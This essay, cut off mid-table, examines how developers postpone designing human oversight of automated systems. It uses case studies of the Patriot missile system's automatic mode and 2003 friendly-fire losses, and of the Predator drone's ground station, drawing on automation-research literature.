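# Demonstrations that postpone the question of human oversight, and whether the oversight design catches up

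## What it means to specify human oversight

Human oversight of an automated system is the arrangement by which people watch the system and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Most automation depends on some such arrangement, including air-defence batteries, cars that steer themselves and software agents that handle office tasks. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer on air-defence command, repeat the engineer Thomas Sheridan's observation that few automated systems leave no tasks at all to a human operator.

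An oversight design specifies who supervises a system, what they see, how long they have to respond, what they can stop, and how each of these arrangements was tested. A capability demonstration is a trial, contest, prototype deployment or product launch meant to show what a system can do. A developer can complete one without any oversight design. Deferral means going ahead with a demonstration while any part of that design is missing.

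Postponing decisions about human oversight can be reasonable. A machine behind a fence with nobody near it needs little supervision, and some questions about oversight can be answered only once a system is in use. Hawley and colleagues advise designers to plan for a debugging period in the field, because developers often fail to foresee the problems their automation will create. Postponement becomes a problem if those questions are never answered, or are answered only after harm has occurred.

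### Approval and veto

Sheridan ranked automation on a ten-level scale, from level 1, where the operator does everything without the computer's help, to level 10, where the computer acts alone and ignores the operator. Most arguments about oversight concern the middle of the scale. At level 5 the computer carries out an action only if the operator approves it. At level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action and then acts. If the operator does nothing, whether from distraction, overload or doubt, the computer therefore acts at level 6 but not at level 5.

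In-the-loop control means that the system does not act until a person approves. One example is launching nuclear missiles, which Hawley and colleagues treat as out of the question without human consent. Supervisory, or on-the-loop, control means that the system acts by itself unless a person intervenes. The Phalanx gun on warships works this way. *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen's chapter on military AI, describes how a person activates the gun, which then finds, tracks and fires at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits that operators have set. It will also fire on a friendly target that fits those limits. People watch it in real time and can disable it.

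Sheridan used "supervisory control" more broadly, for any setting where a person instructs a computer that then runs a process from moment to moment. The narrower sense is more useful here because it specifies who must act to prevent a mistake.

Residual functions are the tasks left to people because the automation cannot do them, or cannot do them cheaply. A chemical plant may run and shut down automatically, yet need an operator to start it up and deal with anything abnormal. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office, where managers trusted a faulty accounting system over the people using it, and 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues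 conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent all errors, which is a reason to examine more of an oversight design than its control mode.

### Five questions

An oversight design has to answer five questions:

1. Who supervises? The answer names a role, says how many machines one person watches, and gives that person the authority to overrule them.
2. What do they see? A supervisor needs to know what the system is doing and what it will do next, in a form that someone other than its developers can read.
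3. How long do they have? This is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the last moment at which stopping the system still helps.
4. What can they stop? A supervisor may be able to halt one action, the whole system, or nothing until the current action has finished.
5. How did anyone test this? A test puts the intended supervisors in front of the system, makes something go wrong, and measures whether they catch it in time.

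Operators have long complained about the matters on this list. David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University, has studied automation failures for several decades. His *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (2015) sets typical complaints from operators beside typical replies from developers. Operators want to know what the machine is doing, why, what it will do next, and "How do I stop it from doing that?" Developers answer that the system performed as designed and that the people behaved erratically. Both groups can be right if nobody designed how people would supervise the machine.

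Aviation provides more systematic evidence. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists the findings of a 2025 re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. Flight crews could not always tell who or what had authority over a given function. The cues were sometimes too ambiguous for them to diagnose a misbehaving system, and important alerts could get lost among many others. Problems could arise in busy phases of flight, when the crew had less time than expected. In some cases the automation counteracted or overruled the crew's attempts to fix the problem. These findings correspond fairly closely to the questions about authority, information, time and the power to stop. Because the re-analysis covered only flights on which something had already gone wrong, it can show how oversight breaks down but not how often.

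Testing is probably the easiest of the five to skip, because a developer can test a great deal without testing the supervision. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, which describes a method for evaluating people and machines together, criticizes current practice for checking individual components and missing how the human-machine team performs as problems get harder. The university is promoting its own method, which is a reason for some caution, but the distinction is sound. A camera and a stop button can each pass their tests even if the person who must notice something on the camera and press the button has never tried to do both.

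### An invented warehouse robot

Suppose a company builds a robot that fetches boxes. In a demonstration, the robot collects and delivers all twenty boxes from a clear aisle while an engineer stands by the wall with a laptop. The company films the run without cuts or tricks, and a warehouse owner places an order.

The robot demonstration succeeded but left five questions about human oversight open. Nobody has decided whether the shift manager, who already looks after forty people, or the manufacturer's staff in another city will watch the robot once the engineer goes home. The laptop shows diagnostic logs that the shift manager cannot read. The robot travels at two metres a second, so if a worker steps out three metres ahead of it, a supervisor has a second and a half to react. The stop button is on the robot's back and halts the wheels but not the arm. Nothing went wrong during the demonstration,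 so nobody knows whether a person would have noticed a problem in time.

Machines like this have become much easier to build. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) calls the present a golden age for deploying robots and credits parts that other industries have made cheap, such as phone cameras, scooter motors and three-dollar processors. His warning that demo videos are not sufficient applies to the warehouse owner.

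### How a deferral can end

What happens after the order can go six ways. The table defines each outcome and applies it to the robot.

| Outcome | Definition | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Specified before launch | All five answers exist, tested, before operational use | The company trains shift managers and stages failures before it ships |
| Caught up | Answers are missing at launch, and someone later supplies and tests them all | A year of near misses leads to a new screen, a trained supervisor and a trial |
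| Partly caught up | Some missing answers arrive and at least one does not | The supervisor gets a screen, but nobody tests whether it helps |
| Replaced by another arrangement | A different safeguard takes over from the intended supervisor | The owner closes the aisle to people |
| Never supplied | The system stays in use without the missing answers | The robot works on, and the shift manager looks up now and then |
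| Lapsed | Nobody fields the system, so the question falls away | The owner cancels the order |

Replacement can be the best of the six results. When a failure unfolds within seconds, no screen or training will make a human supervisor fast enough. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that such failures need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

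Lag is the time from first operational use to a tested oversight design. If the robot starts work in June and the owner completes a successful trial of its supervision the following November, the lag is seventeen months. Lag is measured from operational use because a demonstration in an empty aisle exposes few people to harm, and it ends with a test because an instruction in a manual may not work. A system whose oversight is specified before launch has no lag, but if the oversight design is never produced, the lag grows for as long as the system runs. Lag can't be measured for a lapsed project.

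### Why supervision is hard to add late

Bainbridge gave several reasons why hiring someone to watch a robot after it proves troublesome works badly. The first is attention. Drawing on vigilance studies that go back to 1950, she wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Hawley and colleagues, relying on later work, call it "difficult". In either case, a person whose whole job is to wait for a rare failure will probably miss it. The traditional fix is to make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm is better, but someone still has to notice when it fails.

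Someone who notices a problem may still not be ready to act. Bainbridge reported that operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor called in by an alarm has no such time to prepare and must decide with very little information. Skills also fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent a year monitoring may take over as a novice, when the process is already going wrong and requires more skill than usual.

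Specifying human oversight also means specifying the operator's job. When designers automate everything they can, they leave people with an arbitrary collection of tasks. Hawley and colleagues, who wrote after Patriot missile batteries had fired on friendly aircraft in Iraq, describe two ways this can make the job unreasonable. The workload can be wrong, and too little work can do more damage than too much. Or the tasks may not fit together coherently, so that the operator never forms a working picture of what the machine is doing and cannot step in usefully when it fails. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched it back to manual.

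Bainbridge's deepest objection is that a company installs automation because it decides faster or better than a person, and then asks a person to confirm that it is deciding correctly. If the computer weighs more factors, more quickly, than anyone can follow, the supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable. She argued that where people must monitor the details of a decision, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Timing matters so much because a developer can add a new screen or a training course after a demonstration, but making the machine slower and easier to follow means building a different one. By then, the developer will have used the demonstration to sell the fast one.

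Users cannot easily make up for the gap either. Hawley and colleagues point out that operators of simple equipment often compensate for a poor design, and that automation makes this harder. They also cite experiments by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which automation failures harmed performance more when the automation was more reliable. A good safety record can therefore weaken the supervision needed for the remaining failures. Much of this evidence comes from laboratory studies and from experience in control rooms and cockpits, which does not settle how well a particular driver or programmer will cope. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who expects an untrained person to watch a mostly reliable machine and catch its rare mistakes.

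### The demonstration gap and the dilemma of control

Woods explains more generally why demonstrations mislead. In a 2016 article that Schraagen quotes, he wrote that simulation and rapid prototyping have made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". Real conditions are far from ideal, so a system needs enough robustness to work outside the demonstration. Woods credited the wording to a 2013 communication from the control engineer John Doyle and his colleague D. Alderson.

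This point about machines bears on supervisors because of another of Woods's arguments, which he took from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Automation is literal-minded, meaning that it acts correctly on its model of the world but cannot detect when the world has stopped matching the model. People have to spot the mismatch and repair it. A demonstration under ideal conditions removes the mismatches and the supervisor's work with them, so the closer the conditions are to ideal, the less anyone learns about whether a person could have done that work.

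Demonstrations reveal little, but waiting for experience before fixing the oversight can make it harder to fix. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in 1980. Controlling a technology requires knowing that it has harmful effects and being able to change it. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but too little is known about the harm to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the motor car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee what it would do to the air. By the time the effects were plain, too much else had come to depend on the car.

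Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct, where people find mistakes quickly and can undo them cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objected that ease of correction costs money, and that a developer who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it. He added that when time is short, as in a race to be first to market, a less flexible course may be just as reasonable. Developers who defer oversight could make the same argument.

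The defence is weaker for supervision than for most effects of a new technology, because much of the relevant knowledge is old. Nobody in 1908 had measured the effects of millions of exhaust pipes, but the half-hour limit on attention was published long before anyone asked a driver to watch a car steer itself. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, regulation often lags and then catches up when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as dirty cars did, but catching up is harder when the risk depends heavily on how people respond to the technology. Human oversight partly fits both cases, because the general weaknesses of human monitors are well known but the habits people will form around a particular product are not. The article counts a late start as a success only if the damage done in the meantime is not sudden or irreversible,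 which is a harder condition to meet for weapons and self-steering cars than for exhaust fumes.

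## The Patriot missile system's automatic mode

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against ballistic missiles and can also shoot down aircraft. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers watch the radar picture. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

Patriot's history is useful for studying oversight because John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, followed the system for more than 35 years. Hawley, the lead author of the primer on air-defence command, studied Patriot before the Army fielded it and warned about it in 1992. After its crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, he led the laboratory's work on what had gone wrong. Much of this history rests on his account of an institution that ignored his advice, but official British and American inquiries reached the same main conclusions.

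### Two modes with different origins

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer tracks and classifies targets but does not fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. These modes correspond roughly to levels 5 (approval) and 6 (veto) on Sheridan's scale. Operators can also destroy a missile in flight if they realize in time that it is heading for the wrong target.

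Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a small step beyond Hawk, an earlier air-defence missile. The firing logic for its automatic mode came from elsewhere. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorised Safeguard to fire, its computer ran most of the battle without human input. That was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot operates much lower, in crowded airspace where misidentification is far more likely, yet its automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

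Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal way to use Patriot. The early studies Hawley worked on suggested that it shouldn't be, at least against aircraft, because the firing logic was too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was available from Safeguard and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

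This was a defensible way to postpone the question of oversight, because nobody needs to design supervision for a mode that nobody uses. But the switch remained on the console, and only guidance kept crews from using a mode they had no good way to supervise.

### The Gulf War as a demonstration

The 1991 Gulf War changed how the Army used Patriot. Upgrades begun in 1988 had given the system a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and Iraq was now firing Scuds. These engagements are too fast and complex for a person to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army badly wanted this capability, but using it meant relying on a mode that its own guidance had ruled out.

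The demonstration was poor evidence that Patriot could hit Scuds. The Pentagon first claimed 41 hits on 42 targeted Scuds, according to UPI (2003), then reduced its estimate to 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in Israel. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the rate at about 9 per cent, and the MIT professor Ted Postol put it close to zero. Eight years after the war, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) were still reviewing the competing analyses in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*.

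The war was worse evidence about oversight. Patriot units spent it on "weapons hold", which let crews fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. They fired on no allied aircraft, but the war never seriously tested whether a crew in automatic mode would notice the system mistaking one for a missile. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls of that kind.

In 1988, the military jammed radios and IFF (identification friend or foe, a coded exchange that identifies friendly aircraft) during an exercise called Green Flag. When friendly fighters strayed into missile zones, Patriot batteries "fired on" them half the time, UPI reported. With IFF working again, the rate fell to 6 per cent. A 1993 test in crowded airspace also produced levels of simulated friendly fire that the National Research Council called unacceptably high.

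In one simulation, friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile ones did so for at least 90. If crews waited 60 seconds before firing, friendly fire would fall by 86 per cent without letting more hostile aircraft through. But crews cannot wait a minute when a ballistic missile is about to land, so the rule helps only if the system can already tell an aircraft from a missile, which it failed to do in 2003.

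Hawley spent part of 1992 on a project at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school. After reading the research on people and automation, he concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He argued this with system and training developers but did not persuade them, so he wrote a paper to focus the discussion. The laboratory published a version of it, the primer, only in 2005, after the shootdowns, so the primer is not proof of what he predicted beforehand. But Hawley recalls that a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team, who had a copy of the original, told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

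After the Gulf War, the Army put less experienced soldiers in its Patriot crews and gave them less training, roughly the opposite of what the paper implied.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives an RAF board of inquiry's findings on the next few minutes.

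The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know they were failing to identify themselves. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the battery could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes that coalition aircraft were using.

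As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and got no response to their IFF (identification friend or foe) query. They fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

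The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different things, such as the whole time the track was on the screen and the time left once it looked like a threat. The difference matters because the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held off firing. They had been trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", with little time spent on false alarms. US investigators also concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

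This case counts against the view that human approval is enough. The British summary does not specify which mode the battery was in, but it describes soldiers who had to decide whether to fire, and fired. They relied on a symbol the computer had chosen and had little other information.

### The F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and disabled it. UPI cited a *Washington Post* report that the crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode, which would mean nobody was supervising it.

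Commanders had meanwhile looked for a way to prevent another shootdown like the Tornado's. They kept batteries in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. In effect, they used standby as an approval step, though nobody had designed it for that purpose.

The radars were also showing missiles that did not exist. Before the invasion, Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion, saw an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, burst into the operations centre and shout at the soldiers not to shoot (*Blue On Blue*, 2004). The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly hit a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had already seen false tracks, but an internal Army briefing acknowledged that units in Kuwait never got the information. Raytheon's training system could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could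 not practise recognizing them.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, a ballistic missile track appeared on the battalion's screens. Riggs's unnamed sources told him that several batteries seemed to be tracking it, and that the display showed a predicted impact at the position of one of them, Echo Battery. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

Hawley believes that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Echo's crew could have opened a display showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot returning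 from a bombing raid in his F/A-18.

Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Hawley writes that interference had created a false track, and that when the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker, it found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's aircraft. Riggs's sources thought the aircraft itself had appeared as a missile. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so this may never be settled.

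The same sources described a near miss about 100 miles to the south, where another battery's screen also showed White's flight leader as a missile. That crew had orders to launch, but they were further from the supposed threat and had more time, so they checked the flight data and held their fire. One anonymous account is thin evidence, but it suggests that the information needed to avoid the mistake was available and that Echo's crew had too little time to use it.

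Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its investigation, which attributed White's death to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this recommendation was unwarranted and made in hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

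The Air Force reacted more drastically. It barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved. Incoming missiles often leave too little time for that approval, so the decision largely removed Patriot from combat. This did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop.

### Two wrong launches in eleven

US batteries carried out eleven engagements during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and all nine engagements were successful or probably successful. The other two killed three friendly airmen.

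A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), explained how a system can be right almost all the time and still produce such a ratio. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days, while some 60 Patriot units monitored the airspace. If every unit had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. The real number was lower, though the panel put the possible observations in the millions. Two fatal errors in that many opportunities is an extremely low rate, but because there were only nine real targets, those errors made up nearly a fifth of the engagements. An operator who learned from daily experience that Patriot was reliable would have been right about the tracks in general but badly mistaken about the ones that led to a launch.

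The panel called the missile defence a substantial success. It also found that IFF had performed "very poorly", that batteries could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and that Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended fixing IFF, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, and changing the software, displays and training so that operators had more control. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) quotes an extract from the full classified report recommending that crews also practise on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises".

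Hawley himself accepts that crews need a high level of automation if dozens of missiles arrive at once, and that operators who distrust the system too much can also fail. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say without adding much delay. He had earlier asked why Patriot was allowed to target aircraft at all, since no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. A Pentagon official told UPI that blocking Patriot from engaging aircraft was feasible. For that war, such a block looks like a better safeguard than a more attentive crew, because it would not have depended on anyone's vigilance.

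Raytheon's spokesman responded that the panel had confirmed the system performed as designed. This closely resembles the developers' reply that Woods describes. The claim may well be true, but the design assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes.

### How warnings became training problems

The Army Research Laboratory's inquiry began in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, emailed to ask how to establish vigilance in a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team traced the problem to the system's design. Patriot's developers had paid little explicit attention to most of what an oversight design should cover: which tasks would be left for operators, whether people could reasonably do them, how to train operators, and how all this would affect the reliability of the whole system.

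An Army manager then asked how two decades of human-factors work on Patriot could have missed all this. Hawley reviewed the available assessments and test reports, and reported his findings in 2007. The Army had set up MANPRINT, its formal programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, in the mid-1980s, after fielding Patriot. The programme's early assessors concentrated on controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires. They kept using much the same methods while upgrades turned Patriot's operators into supervisors of a largely automatic system.

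Problems like those of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier tests. Officials usually dismissed them as isolated training issues that someone could fix later, and most were never addressed. In the assessments, Hawley found no discussion of the underlying problem, which was that crews were losing the ability to supervise the system.

Army procedure helps explain why so little came of them. When a test reveals a hardware or software fault, the programme manager has to produce a "get well" plan before the Army releases the system, and an independent evaluator monitors the plan's progress. No such rule covered training. The evaluator could tell the Army's training command about a deficiency but judged that it had no authority to demand a plan. Classifying a deficiency as a training problem therefore removed the deadline for dealing with it. The Army also assumed that operators would compensate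 for Patriot's known weakness in classifying targets, but never tested this.

Hawley's findings are more credible because he was criticizing his own profession as well as the Army's leadership. His review gives no count of missed warnings, so it can't show what share of them a more alert assessor could have recognized at the time.

### The coordination centre and its test

The Army tried to redesign the oversight, mainly by adding a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post, modelled loosely on the combat information centres of Navy cruisers. If it worked, firing decisions would move there from the old arrangement centred on two people in a van. The Army planned to test the centre with new software meant to fix many of the faults of 2003. It had to demonstrate that the centre gave people a better picture of the air battle and that they could act on it in time.

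The test unit trained from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006. Hawley's team grew alarmed as they watched it complete its scheduled training events without reaching the required standard of performance. During the test itself, friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Many of the human failings from Iraq appeared again.

These results are hard to interpret because an undertrained crew may fail even with a good design, so the test could not clearly separate the value of the new centre from the crews' lack of skill. Organizers made this worse by rescripting events to work around what the crews could not do. Hawley calls this kind of event a "hollow test", a term he borrows from the Government Accountability Office. It meets the requirement to hold a test but teaches people little about the system. Even so, the Army's evaluators concluded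 that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided.

Hawley's team nevertheless came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, on the promise that someone would fix the problems later. The request for release mostly ignored the human-performance findings. After three deaths and several investigations, the Army was again treating the crew's ability to supervise the system as something it could fix after fielding.

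One of the changes that followed was a new control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a target. It replaced the improvised use of standby and avoided its drawbacks. On Sheridan's scale, it moved crews that used it from vetoing engagements back towards approving them.

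Training changed less. Hawley's team and the air-defence school demonstrated a course based on deliberate practice on difficult cases, with good results. Units could then obtain the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. After another operational test, Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of testing, again found that Patriot required more expertise than Army training supplied. Gilmore's office, DOT&E, reported that a user test of the next major software build ran from May 2012 to January 2013.

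### "Positive human control"

By 2017, Hawley saw real improvements. He thought perhaps the most important was that the Army accepted that Patriot was not always right. The Army had also added checks to the chain of command for engagements, and trainees practised on incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classifications. The Air Force still held the authority to fire.

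But training time had not grown much, and routine reassignments still took soldiers out of the job before they had mastered it. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

Patriot therefore fits the "partly caught up" outcome, with outside approval from the Air Force replacing some of the crew's role. Crews got a better way to withhold fire, but no test had shown that they could reliably recognize when to use it. The lag had reached 33 years, counting from first operational use in 1984, and had not ended. Counting from 1991, when crews first used automatic mode in combat, is fairer and still gives 26 years.

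Hawley wrote that systems like Patriot had operated for about two decades under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Developers and commanders could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In his experience, the requirement had hardly affected how anyone designed or used air defences.

A usable definition of positive human control had been available since at least 2006. Hawley and colleagues proposed that a decision to shoot, or not to shoot, must come from conscious problem-solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. The crew that shot down the Tornado probably did not meet this standard, because they had little basis for judging whether the computer was right, although they did meet the looser requirement that a person decide to fire. The stricter definition is much harder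 to enforce. An inspector can check whether someone is sitting at the console, but finding out whether that person is thinking critically requires realistic tests with planned surprises, which the Army had struggled to run.

### Successor systems and recent losses

The Army's successor command system, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), is meant to connect radars and launchers that used to work separately. This addresses one cause of the 2003 shootdowns, since a crew that can draw on other units' sensors is less likely to have only a misleading symbol to go on. In 2007, Hawley listed an integrated battle command system among the promising developments for human control, but he complained in the same report that developers of Patriot's planned successors were still not designing the operators' work alongside the technology.

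Ten years later, he saw the same habit in the development programmes for successor systems. Developers left most serious evaluation until the design was nearly complete, when there was rarely time or money to rethink it. He did not name IBCS in that passage, and his remark is too general and too old to judge it by. Judging IBCS requires knowing whether ordinary crews hold their fire in time when they face false tracks that nobody has warned them about. A better-connected network could make that easier, but it could also make a false track look better confirmed. Riggs's sources said that something like this happened in 2003, when several batteries seemed to be tracking the same missile.

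Recent friendly-fire losses do not add to the case against Patriot. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 to Kuwaiti air defences, which might suggest a ground-based missile. Within days, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed press reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that the pilot may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones, although the US military had not publicly confirmed this. In December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reported that CENTCOM's preliminary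 assessment blamed incorrect targeting by another US aircraft.

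## The Predator drone's control station

The MQ-1 Predator was a propeller-driven US Air Force drone that could watch an area for about 24 hours. Its crew worked from the ground over a radio or satellite link, flying the aircraft and pointing its cameras partly by hand and partly through an autopilot. This was a more familiar job than that of Patriot crews, who supervised a computer that picked out targets.

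It was clear who was in charge of a Predator. The neglected parts of its oversight design were what the crew could see, how fast they could take over from the autopilot, and testing whether ordinary crews could do so. These depended on the ground station, because the crew had no other way to see the aircraft or stop it.

### A shortcut around normal acquisition

Predator began as an Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration (ACTD), a route the Pentagon created in 1994 to get prototypes to users quickly. In 1986, a presidential commission had complained that major weapons took too long to develop and recommended building and testing prototypes early. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1998), an ACTD project built supposedly mature technology into a prototype and gave military users two to four years to judge its value. The users could then keep the prototypes, with money to run them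 for two more years.

In *Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations (ACTD)*, Mol (1998), an Air Force acquisition officer, compared this route with normal acquisition. A normal programme needed a formal requirements document and a six-year budget. An ACTD prototype did not have to meet such a document, and the project needed funding only for the demonstration and the two years of use that followed. The verdict of users in the field mattered most. A project could postpone its final requirements, training courses, maintenance plans and much of its independent testing.

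Postponing this work was reasonable, since there is little point in designing a training course for an aircraft that nobody may want. But the approach depended on someone doing the work before the military bought the aircraft in large numbers. GAO found that the guidance allowed a prototype to go straight into production if its capability was "adequate", but did not define the word.

### From Bosnia to production

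The Pentagon awarded the Predator contract in January 1994, for ten aircraft and three ground stations. The first aircraft flew that June. In 1995, the programme office sent three Predators to Albania for missions over Bosnia. Hostile fire brought down one, and engine trouble brought down another. The office took the remaining aircraft home after four months and returned with an upgraded system in March 1996.

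Mol reports that the programme office and its contractors operated the aircraft at first because the Air Force had no units organized or trained to do so. The office did not develop a formal training programme during the 30-month demonstration. The Air Force activated a Predator squadron in July 1995, but the squadron could not take full control until October 1996, after the demonstration had ended. The early flights therefore resembled the warehouse trial with the engineer standing by, and provided little evidence of how ordinary crews would manage the aircraft.

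The Pentagon's test office found the system deficient in reliability, documentation and pilot training. It also noted that the demonstration had not tested training or staffing needs. Predator nevertheless became the only one of the first eleven completed ACTD projects to move into production. According to Mol, it did so fourteen months after the demonstration ended and only about a month after its formal requirements were approved. The operational testers, who had originally been left out of the demonstration, struggled to evaluate an aircraft whose configuration kept changing. GAO concluded that the demonstration may have clarified Predator's military usefulness but had not established its suitability for service.

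The Air Force soon added a weapon. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an air-power research group, says armed Predators were in Uzbekistan three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and praises the Air Force's Big Safari office for its speed. According to Duray (2019), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, a Predator fired a Hellfire missile on the night of 7 October, in the opening stage of the war in Afghanistan. An unarmed reconnaissance demonstration had never needed to establish who could authorize a shot. That question now mattered a great deal, because both the Pentagon and the CIA were under orders to use the aircraft against Osama bin Laden. We can tell from these dates how quickly the armed aircraft arrived, but not who had the authority to fire or whether officials had decided this beforehand.

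### Screens, menus and keys

Draper and Ruff's *Multi-Sensory Displays and Visualization Techniques Supporting the Control of Unmanned Air Vehicles* describes the main console, which Air Force researchers copied for a simulator. The pilot sat on the left with a stick, throttle and rudder controls. A sensor operator sat on the right and steered the camera used to search for targets. Each had a map on an upper screen, video at eye level and two smaller displays below. The pilot usually watched video from the aircraft's nose, with flight readings laid over it as on a fighter's head-up display.

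The crew got almost all their information about the aircraft by sight. A pilot on board feels turbulence, but a Predator pilot saw only a shaking picture and might not recognize the cause. Over a satellite link, the crew could also wait several seconds to see the aircraft respond to a command.

Other faults came from the layout of the station. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, collected them from earlier work, mainly a report by the Air Force's Anthony Tvaryanas.

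| Feature | How it worked | Cost to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Nose camera | It showed only 30 degrees of the view ahead | No side vision, even during take-off and landing |
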